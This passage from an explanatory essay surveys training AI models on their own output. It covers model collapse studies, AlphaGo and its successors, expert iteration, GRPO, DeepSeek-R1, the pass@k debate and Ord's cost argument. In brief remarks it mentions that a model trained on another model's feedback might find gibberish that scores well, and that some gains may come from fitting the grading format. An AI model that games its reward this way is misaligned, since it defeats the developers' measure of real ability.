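Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, uses several of these arguments in the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* to defend training new models on the output of old ones. Some of that output depended on computation that the text doesn't show. For example, if a language model plays chess by consulting the chess program Stockfish, a new model can train on the games and learn to play fairly well without any search. The rules of chess already imply everything in the games, but training on them saves the new model an enormous amount of calculation.

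Gwern also argues that old output can preserve data that developers no longer have. According to the essay, OpenAI says it deleted GPT-3's original training data, so the only information a later model gets about some books might come from GPT-3's output. Users give models private documents, and traces of these end up in published text. Even GPT-3's mistakes are useful, because a new model that can recognise GPT-3's style can learn to treat text in that style as less reliable.

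The argument about lost books is the weakest of these. A model reproduces common ideas more reliably than obscure details, which are lost first when models train on other models' output. GPT-3's output might preserve the plot of a famous novel, but a new model could learn that elsewhere. The arguments from human selection and added computation are stronger because they explain why some output could be better than what the model usually writes.

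Gwern argues that the collapse results don't apply to real training, because developers never discard all their real data and train only on random model output. That is a fair objection to studies in which each generation of data replaces the last, but it doesn't address the work of Dohmatob and colleagues, who assume that the real data remain in the training set.

### Which results resemble laboratory practice

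Repeated replacement is the least realistic setting. Llama 2's training set had 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3's had about 15 trillion, so the datasets were growing, and developers can keep using old human text if they have a copy. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that training only on synthetic data always leads to collapse in its simple statistical model, but few developers of large models train that way.

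Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where model-written pages are added to human ones and developers may collect both without knowing which is which. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues had their models generate text at random and kept all of it, whereas developers who make synthetic data on purpose usually filter it and often start from a human document.

The fixed mixtures in "Strong Model Collapse" also resemble those used in real training, such as one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones. Of these studies, the one by Kang and colleagues is closest to large-scale pretraining. It found no sign of collapse with rewritten pages, but mixtures with generated textbooks did show the pattern the theory predicts. Kang and colleagues trained on synthetic text for only one generation, so their results can't rule out damage that builds up over generations.

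Li and Zou would put the real data last, which is almost the reverse of one common practice. Kang and colleagues cite a Meta report that describes adding synthetic reasoning data after the main pretraining. Meta's order makes sense if the developer wants the model to reason like the worked solutions in that data, rather than to predict an average web page. In Li and Zou's theory, the solutions would then count as the real data and the web as the flawed substitute.

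None of these studies follows a large model through many generations of training on checked output. A laboratory that uses each model to generate part of its successor's training data is running that experiment itself. Any damage would probably appear first in rare knowledge that no checker tests.

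## How AlphaGo and AlphaZero taught themselves

DeepMind's Go programs got far better by training on their own output, which can make other models worse. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from games against itself and became much stronger than the best human players. Unlike the models in the collapse studies, it had a search through possible moves that improved on the network's first guesses, and the rules of Go determined who had won. People who want self-play for language models usually have this kind of training in mind.

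### AlphaGo and its human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrowed the search with two neural networks. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on the likely moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

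DeepMind trained these networks in three stages:

1. The policy network learned to imitate people, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.
2. A copy of that network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made its moves more likely when it won and less likely when it lost. The copy then beat the original in more than 80% of games.
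3. The improved copy played itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each from a different game. Training on whole human games had worked badly. Successive positions differ by only one stone and share a result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions.

AlphaGo chose its moves in a match by exploring possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search. It judged new positions partly with the value network and partly by having a faster, weaker policy play the game to the end. Giving the two judgments equal weight worked better than using either alone.

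AlphaGo's search took its move probabilities from the first-stage policy, trained on human games, although the second-stage policy, trained by reinforcement learning, was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained policy worked better in the search, "presumably" because people choose a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This explanation is plausible, because if a policy gives 99% to its favourite move and almost nothing to the right one, the search may never look at the right one. The forum post *Planning in LLMs* compares this to the loss of variety in some language models after fine-tuning on human feedback. The reinforcement-learning policy was still useful, because its games produced a better value network than the human-trained policy's games did.

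AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### One full cycle

AlphaGo Zero did without the human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it used a single network that started with random weights. For any position, the network gives a list of move probabilities, p, and a value, v, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. Training repeats these steps:

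1. **Search.** The program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a path through possible future moves, and at every position on the path it picks the move with the highest

   Q + c × P × √(ΣN) / (1 + N)

   Q is the average value found after that move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is how many simulations have tried it. ΣN is the total for all moves in the position, and the constant c sets how much to explore. When the path reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the result goes into the averages of every move on the path. What is good for one player counts as bad for the other.
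2. **Move.** The share of visits each move received becomes a new policy, π. The program picks its first 30 moves at random in proportion to π, for variety, and after that plays the most visited move.
3. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Each position gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if not.
4. **Training.** Gradient descent changes the weights to reduce

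   (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

   The first term moves v towards the result, and the second moves p towards π.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches. Noise added to the move probabilities at the start of each search gives every move some chance of being explored. A new network replaced the one generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games.

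### A position with three moves

Suppose a player has three legal moves and the search has run 100 simulations. With c = 1, the bonus for move A is 0.60 × 10 / (1 + 29) = 0.20.

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Q + bonus | New policy π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 29 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 67 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 4 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

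The network gave A a higher probability than B, but the positions after B have had a higher average value, so the next simulation would try B again. If it reached a position worth −0.38 to the player, B's average would fall to (67 × 0.30 − 0.38) / 68, or 0.29. Move C gets as large a bonus as A because the search has hardly tried it, but C still ranks last because its average is poor.

If the search stops at 100 simulations, the visit counts give the new policy in the last column. The program uses visit counts instead of average values because a move with few visits can have a high average by luck, while a move gets many visits only if it keeps looking good.

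Suppose the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player went on to win. The first term of the training formula is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second, with natural logarithms, is

−(0.29 ln 0.60 + 0.67 ln 0.30 + 0.04 ln 0.10) = 1.05

It would fall to 0.76 if p matched π exactly. Training therefore raises the probability the network gives B and its estimate of the position's value. In similar positions later, the network will favour B from the start, so the search can spend its simulations looking further ahead.

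The result of one game is a poor guide to a position's value, since the winner may have been losing until the opponent blundered. Over millions of games, such accidents largely average out. The exact scores of finished games also help the network evaluate late positions. A search from slightly earlier positions can then use those evaluations, and the network gradually becomes more accurate on positions closer to the opening.

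Because π covers all the moves, promising alternatives like A keep some probability. This may be why AlphaGo Zero could use a policy trained by reinforcement learning in its search, even though the original AlphaGo did better with one trained on human games.

### Games, training time and results

AlphaZero extended the cycle to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It allowed for draws, ran 800 simulations per move in training and always used its latest network to generate games. The AlphaZero training times and match results below come from *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). The numbers of games come from their earlier preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

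| Program | Training games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
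| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million in a 34-hour preprint run | 13 days in the published run | Won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs whose evaluation methods people had refined by hand. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a strong library of opening moves.

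The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one. The programs also needed far more practice than people do. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would play 182,500, and AlphaGo Zero played about 27 times as many in three days. The programs remained less sample-efficient than people, but self-play made games so easy to generate that this hardly mattered.

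Self-play produced strong Go programs both with and without human games to start from. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did (54.3% compared with 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master began with human games, then used the same kind of self-play, and beat top professionals 60–0 online. Master's result is encouraging for language models, which have to start from human text.

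*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program can be both general and strong. Only the method was general, though, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The network that mastered chess can't play Go.

### What made the cycle work

The cycle depended on five conditions, and language tasks meet them to very different degrees.

- **Exact rules.** AlphaZero could compute the position after any move, so its search could look ahead without error about what a move does. Formal mathematics and self-contained computer programs also have exact rules. Conversations and business plans don't, because no program can calculate exactly how a customer will respond.
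- **A certain result.** The rules of Go give every finished game an indisputable score. A proof checker does much the same for formal proofs, including those of DeepMind's AlphaProof. There is no equivalent for an essay or a strategy, so developers have to rely on the judgment of people or other models. A commenter on *Planning in LLMs* expects a model trained from scratch on another model's feedback to find gibberish that gets high scores, instead of learning to write well.
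- **Free resets.** After a loss, the program starts a new game, and the only cost is computation. Many language tasks have this too, since a model can attempt the same equation or programming exercise thousands of times. A model negotiating with a real supplier can't go back and try a different opening offer.
- **An opponent of matching strength.** A copy of the program is always about as good as the program itself, so games stay challenging as it improves. Most language tasks have no opponent, and an algebra problem doesn't get harder as the model gets better. Developers have to keep finding harder problems or have models set tasks for themselves.
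- **A search that reliably beats the raw network.** AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it simply played its favourite move, and 5,185 with search. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.) Language models have a partial equivalent. Writing out reasoning before answering often helps, as it did in the ATLAS tests, and so does choosing among many attempts if a program can recognise the right one. Without a reliable check, a longer search may just find a more persuasive wrong answer.

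Formal proofs and programming tasks with thorough tests therefore come closest to Go, though they still lack an opponent. Open-ended writing and advice usually share little with Go beyond easy retries, and they lack even those when real people are involved.

The commenter on *Planning in LLMs* asks where the improvement in any self-play scheme would come from. In Go, it can come from computation alone, because nothing outside the rules matters. A language model that practises alone could become much better at proofs, but it would learn nothing about a particular company's customers.

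Starting from scratch is also much harder in language than in Go. Two players who place stones at random will still finish a game with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. Random tokens almost never form a sentence, let alone a proof. *Planning in LLMs* argues that people couldn't rank such gibberish, which would make it extremely difficult to train a language model from scratch on human feedback. Pretraining solves this by giving the model an occasional success to build on.

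### MuZero and learned rules

MuZero, described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), partly removed one of these conditions. It replaced the rules inside the search with a model learned from experience. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts the move probabilities and value from each hidden state. The search can then look several moves ahead without computing what the board would look like.

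Training only requires the hidden state to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so it can leave out details of the board or screen that don't affect the program's decisions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its learned model of Go was good enough for searches up to 100 times as long as those in training. It also set a record across 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program on 42. But searching helped much less in Atari than in Go, and the benefit stopped growing at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari, which would make longer searches less useful because they would explore futures that the game wouldn't produce.

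The paper describes MuZero as having no knowledge of the rules, which is true of the search but not of the whole training setup. MuZero still needed:

- real games to play, in which software applied the true rules and showed it what happened
- the actual rewards, such as points or the winner of a board game
- a list of legal moves in the current position, though not in the imagined ones
- an enormous amount of practice, with 20 billion frames for each Atari game in the main experiment, or more than ten years of continuous play

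Its learned model also assumed that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and the method didn't directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

A language model could plan in a similar way by predicting how a customer would reply to several possible emails and choosing the email with the best predicted reply. But it would need real replies from customers to correct its predictions, while MuZero could correct its own by playing millions of real games.

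## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as an AlphaGo method for language

On tasks with checkable answers, a language model can make many attempts and a program can pick out the ones that worked. This is a crude substitute for AlphaGo Zero's search, which is more dependable than any search language models have. Two training methods, expert iteration and group-based reinforcement learning, use this idea. Researchers still disagree about whether these methods give a model new abilities and about how much more of this training developers can afford.

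### Training on the attempts that worked

Expert iteration, or rejection fine-tuning, repeats the filtering method used for synthetic data. In each round, the model writes solutions and trains on the ones that pass a verifier (a program that judges answers). The improved model then writes the solutions for the next round.

A small example shows why this works and why it slows down. Suppose a model uses method A in 20% of its attempts at a type of problem and method B in the other 80%. Method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B succeeds 20% of the time, so the model solves 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28% of problems. Of its correct solutions, 43% use method A, so a model that learns to imitate them exactly will use A 43% of the time.

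| Round | Attempts using method A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 43% | 37% |
| 2 | 69% | 48% |
| 3 | 87% | 55% |
| 4 | 95% | 58% |

Most of the gain comes in the first three rounds, and the success rate cannot pass 60%, because nothing in the example improves method A or finds a method C. The limit is less strict for real models, which can apply a trick from one kind of problem to another or discover a new one by chance. But real models trained this way also copy everything in a successful attempt, including pointless or invalid steps that happened not to spoil the answer.

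### Comparing attempts with each other

Group-based reinforcement learning also learns from the failures. DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, a job much like that of AlphaGo's value network. GRPO does without the second network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each attempt then gets a score called its advantage:

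advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. (It also limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability.)

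| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets the largest advantage. But if every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This often happens with hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, about 85% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no success. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps a group only if it has at least one right answer and one wrong one.

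The comparison with failures also helps with the pointless steps. If an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two correct attempts and five of the six wrong ones, expert iteration would teach the model to use it. GRPO would discourage it, because one push of +1.73 and five of −0.58 add up to about −1.2.

In DeepSeek's first test, GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-weight model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a harder set.

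Even so, the method learns much less from each attempt than AlphaZero did from each game. AlphaZero's search produced an improved set of move probabilities for every position. GRPO produces one number for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, and that number doesn't show which tokens contributed to the result.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek then applied GRPO on a much larger scale to its base model V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two resulting models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1-Zero's rewards came entirely from fixed rules that checked whether the answer was right or the code ran, and whether the output followed the required format.

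*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%, about level with an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Those figures come from the first version of the paper. Nature Asia's summary of the version that *Nature* published later in 2025 gives 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark.

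R1-Zero is the nearest thing in language to AlphaGo Zero, since nobody showed it how to reason step by step during post-training. It still started from V3, whose pretraining text presumably contained a lot of human reasoning. It was also hard to read and mixed languages within an answer. To fix this, DeepSeek trained the second model, R1, in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
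2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rewards for correct answers and for sticking to one language.
3. A round of expert iteration. The model generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept the best, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 samples, and fine-tuned on them.
4. More reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, with some of the rewards now coming from models that predict human preferences.

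R1 scored 79.8% on the benchmark that Nature Asia quotes, only slightly better than R1-Zero, so the human examples probably improved readability more than mathematical ability. According to Nature Asia, R1 had not yet improved markedly at some tasks, such as software engineering.

R1 was very influential. One researcher told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might have drawn on it in some way. Some people suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which would make the result partly distillation. DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but it didn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check.

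### Tree search in language and in formal proofs

DeepSeek also tried the other half of AlphaGo's method, Monte Carlo tree search, but gave up on it. A language model chooses each token from many thousands, far more than the legal moves in a Go position, and an answer runs to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but then the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also needed a value model to judge unfinished answers, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for repeated rounds of search and training to improve the model.

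DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in November 2025, shows that the full cycle can work in a formal language. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts or rejects each step. It trained by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a model had translated into Lean, and it used a tree search modelled on AlphaZero's. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it earned enough points for a silver medal, though it needed days of computation and the students had only nine hours.

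The checker probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. In Lean, an invalid step fails at once, so the search drops it, and the program has an exact record of what remains to be proved. In ordinary prose, a mistake can go unnoticed for another thousand tokens. AlphaProof also needed many problems, and for the hardest ones it practised on model-generated variants.

### How three forecasts turned out

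In 2023, a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that self-training stops helping after two or three rounds, because a model that has learned to give only its better answers can no longer tell which of them are better. The commenter concluded that no language model of the time could do what AlphaGo Zero did. The forecast was wrong about self-training in general, since R1-Zero kept improving for thousands of steps. A program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate as the model improves. The argument may still hold for models that judge their own work, and expert iteration does level off early in the example above.

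Nesov's September 2024 post *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* raised the idea as a possibility and a danger. AlphaZero had gained its abilities through computation, with no added data, and o1 had shown that developers could train a model of about GPT-4's level to reason usefully at length. Nesov argued that if somebody combined the two cheaply, models with downloadable weights would be more capable than they looked. A company might test such a model, find it harmless and release it, and a few months later anyone could add the reasoning. He thought the need for human labelling might be the obstacle, but that better models could do the labelling themselves.

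This was a good forecast. Four months later, DeepSeek published R1, which it had built on V3, a base model whose weights were already public. The method was even simpler than Nesov had supposed, because R1-Zero needed only a check on the final answer, not labels for its reasoning steps. But R1-Zero also relied on what V3 had learned from human text and on problems with known answers, whereas AlphaZero had got its abilities from computation alone.

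In January 2025, Gwern argued that the main use of a model like o1 was to produce training data for its successor. When o1 solves a hard problem after many false starts, the developer can cut them out and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model then reaches that answer quickly and can use its long reasoning on harder problems. AlphaZero improved through the same cycle, but with tree search instead of long reasoning.

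DeepSeek's third stage does something close to this, and DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train much smaller models. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used o1 to train o3 this way. Gwern also suggested that laboratories might stop offering their best models to customers because the computation would be more valuable for training, but the large laboratories have kept selling access to new models. He qualified his whole argument, writing that until such training clearly carried over to very different tasks, it might prove to be a trick that raises benchmark scores once.

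### Pass@k and the case that nothing new is learned

In Patel's debate, the sceptic said that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining has put in. Testing this requires some way of measuring what a base model could do with luck, and most researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

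pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. For a model with 32 billion weights on a mathematics test called Minerva, the original version was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

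Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@100. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@100 is nearly 100%. If training makes it solve five of them 80% of the time and the other five never, its pass@1 rises to 40% and its pass@100 falls to 50%.

Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it was 5 of 6, with one more that they couldn't decide. The programming results were similar, and passing a full set of tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

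They also found that the base model would have been quite likely to write the trained models' solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model distilled by training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because it had learned something new from R1.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026; not the team that hid filler tokens in long contexts) tracked which internal features changed as a model with 1.5 billion weights was trained on mathematics. The features that grew stronger mostly had to do with layout, such as line breaks between steps, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. When the team strengthened those features directly in the model from before this training, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from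 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Some of the early gains from this kind of training may therefore come from models learning to present answers in the format required for grading.

They also took 29 GSM8K problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29. However, these problems can't have been very hard for it, because it solved them in 23.5% of single attempts.

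### Evidence that training can build new methods

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. Du and colleagues offer a little evidence that it might. After their model had apparently stopped improving, they restarted it and trained it for another 2,000 steps, and its accuracy, ignoring format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. So short experiments may miss slower gains in reasoning. But this was a single small model, and the higher accuracy doesn't show whether it solved problems it couldn't solve before.

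Settling that requires knowing exactly what the base model had learned, which is impossible with web text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a language of letter strings. They trained a model from scratch to apply simple rules in either direction, such as shortening "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model then had to reduce long strings to a single letter, and it was rewarded only for a well-formed answer that ended in the right letter.

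Some strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens, so the model needed shortcuts. One valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a", combining the two rules above. The pretraining text contained no such shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

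The record of its steps shows that it first got better at the simple rules. Valid shortcuts became common later and overtook the simple steps after about 12,500 rounds of training. By the end, most of the shortcuts it used were ones it had found earlier and kept. Expert iteration improved faster at the start but levelled off. It produced plenty of shortcuts, but most were invalid, as we'd expect from a method that copies whatever appears in a successful attempt.

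Pretraining still mattered. If the base model had seen the shortening rules mostly one at a time rather than several in a row, reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts, even when the rules appeared just as often overall.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it the single steps. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four levels too long for single steps, with up to 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required that kind.

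This is the best evidence so far against the sceptic in Patel's debate, but it is limited. The problems are hard because of the cap on length, and with more room the original model might have solved some of them step by step. Shortcuts made from known steps are also only modestly novel. But much of mathematical skill consists of such shortcuts, which turn a long derivation into a move one can make without thinking.

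*Select and Improve* (2026) found less novelty. It fine-tuned models to solve artificial arithmetic problems by working forwards, working backwards, or choosing randomly between the two, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model with both strategies learned to pick the right one for each problem. The models with one strategy mastered the problems that suited it, but they never discovered the other strategy and made essentially no progress on the remaining problems.

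These two results are compatible. A shortcut is a combination of steps the model already takes, so the model will sometimes produce one by accident, and rewarding it can make it more frequent. But a model that always works forwards may never work backwards, so reinforcement learning may have no examples of it to reward.

### Getting past problems the model never solves

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the case where the group formula gives zero. A problem on which every attempt fails contributes nothing to training, so with ordinary reinforcement learning the model learns nothing from the problems that would extend its range.

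Their remedy has three steps. First, they have the model attempt every problem 256 times to find the ones it solves rarely or never. They then pick 20 problems near the limit of what it can solve and fine-tune it on a teacher's worked solutions to them. Finally, they train it with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems chosen so that enough groups of attempts contain a success. They run the whole procedure three times.

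They tested this on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using two years of AIME and MATH500, a selection of 500 competition problems. Plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. The version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. A few dozen worked solutions therefore seem to have been enough to help the models solve problems they couldn't solve before. But the solutions came from outside the models being trained, so the developer of the best model would have to get them from human experts or a different kind of search.

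How much this matters depends partly on what it means for a model to already have an ability. AlphaGo Zero's first network chose moves more or less at random, so it had a tiny chance of playing any game that the final network played, but nobody would say that it could already play Go. Yue and colleagues accept that succeeding within an astronomical number of attempts doesn't show ability, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024, which is a practical number. That is fair for the problems they tested. Still, a success rate of 1 in 1,000 is useless to someone who can't tell which of the 1,000 answers is right, as most users can't. Raising it to 80% improves the product, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

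The believer's picture in Patel's debate (one success in a hundred, then ten, then ninety, then harder problems) has held up fairly well. But a condition the believer mentioned only in passing has turned out to be crucial, which is that the model needs a first success on each new set of problems.

### Ord's argument about cost

Even if reinforcement learning builds abilities, its cost could limit how far it goes. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that this was about to happen.

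His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows AIME scores rising with the computation spent on each answer, the other with the amount of reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, about half the slope on the charts' logarithmic scale. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later OpenAI chart that includes o3 fits this estimate. It shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

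Ord then makes a rougher comparison with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Two published estimates suggest that matching such a step with longer answers takes about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as longer answers do for the same improvement, matching the step that way would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation.

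Reinforcement learning is inefficient partly because each attempt provides little information. Grading a 10,000-token solution as right or wrong gives the model at most one bit, while pretraining gives it a correction at every token.

Developers accepted these costs because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning to begin with. In Ord's illustration, it added 1% to the cost of training o1. Using ten times as much for o3 brought the total to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, which is worthwhile if it saves users from needing three times as many tokens per answer. This stops being a good deal once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, a point that xAI's own chart suggested it had reached with Grok 4 in July 2025. Another tenfold increase then raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, making training 5.5 times as expensive. Ord expected perhaps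 one more jump of that kind, followed mostly by gains from longer reasoning, which has to be paid for each time the model is used.

### What the measured curves add

The slopes are the solid part of Ord's argument. The figure of a million is much less certain because it is the product of several estimates, and an error in any of them changes the result by a large factor. But the slopes come from one company and mostly one competition, on charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers for compute. A score that can't exceed 100% will also flatten out eventually, whether or not the model keeps getting better at harder tasks.

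Khatri, Madaan and colleagues measured such curves directly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), using more than 400,000 chip-hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. They could fit the curve to the early part of a run and predict the rest, and they tested this on a run of 100,000 chip-hours.

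Interconnects' *How to scale RL* describes this kind of prediction as a poorly kept secret of the leading laboratories, simple in principle but hard to copy. It matters commercially because it lets a developer test a method cheaply and drop it if the curve suggests a low ceiling.

These results partly support Ord, who also took his straight lines to be the middle of an S-shaped curve. If a training method has a ceiling, more computation alone won't get past it. However, Khatri and colleagues found that different methods have different ceilings, while many smaller choices affect only how quickly a model reaches its ceiling. Ord's forecast varies the computation but not the method, and in the 2026 studies even small changes to the method made a difference. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model kept improving under GRPO long after expert iteration had stalled on the same problems, and Cai and colleagues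 got more from a few dozen worked solutions than from reinforcement learning alone.

Gwern's argument also implies that if longer reasoning is the cheaper way to improve a model's answers, a developer can pay for it once, train the next model on the results, and give users much of the benefit in shorter answers. Longer reasoning is then a recurring cost, as Ord treats it, only for the part of the benefit that developers can't train into the next model.

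There is no clean test of Ord's forecast yet. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, as the jump on ARC-AGI-3 between GPT-5.6 and Astra shows. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning went into either model. Astra's improvement might be the last one Ord allowed for before further gains become expensive. Better methods may also have made reinforcement learning scale better, or the improvement may have come from something else.

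## Self-play in which a model sets its own tasks

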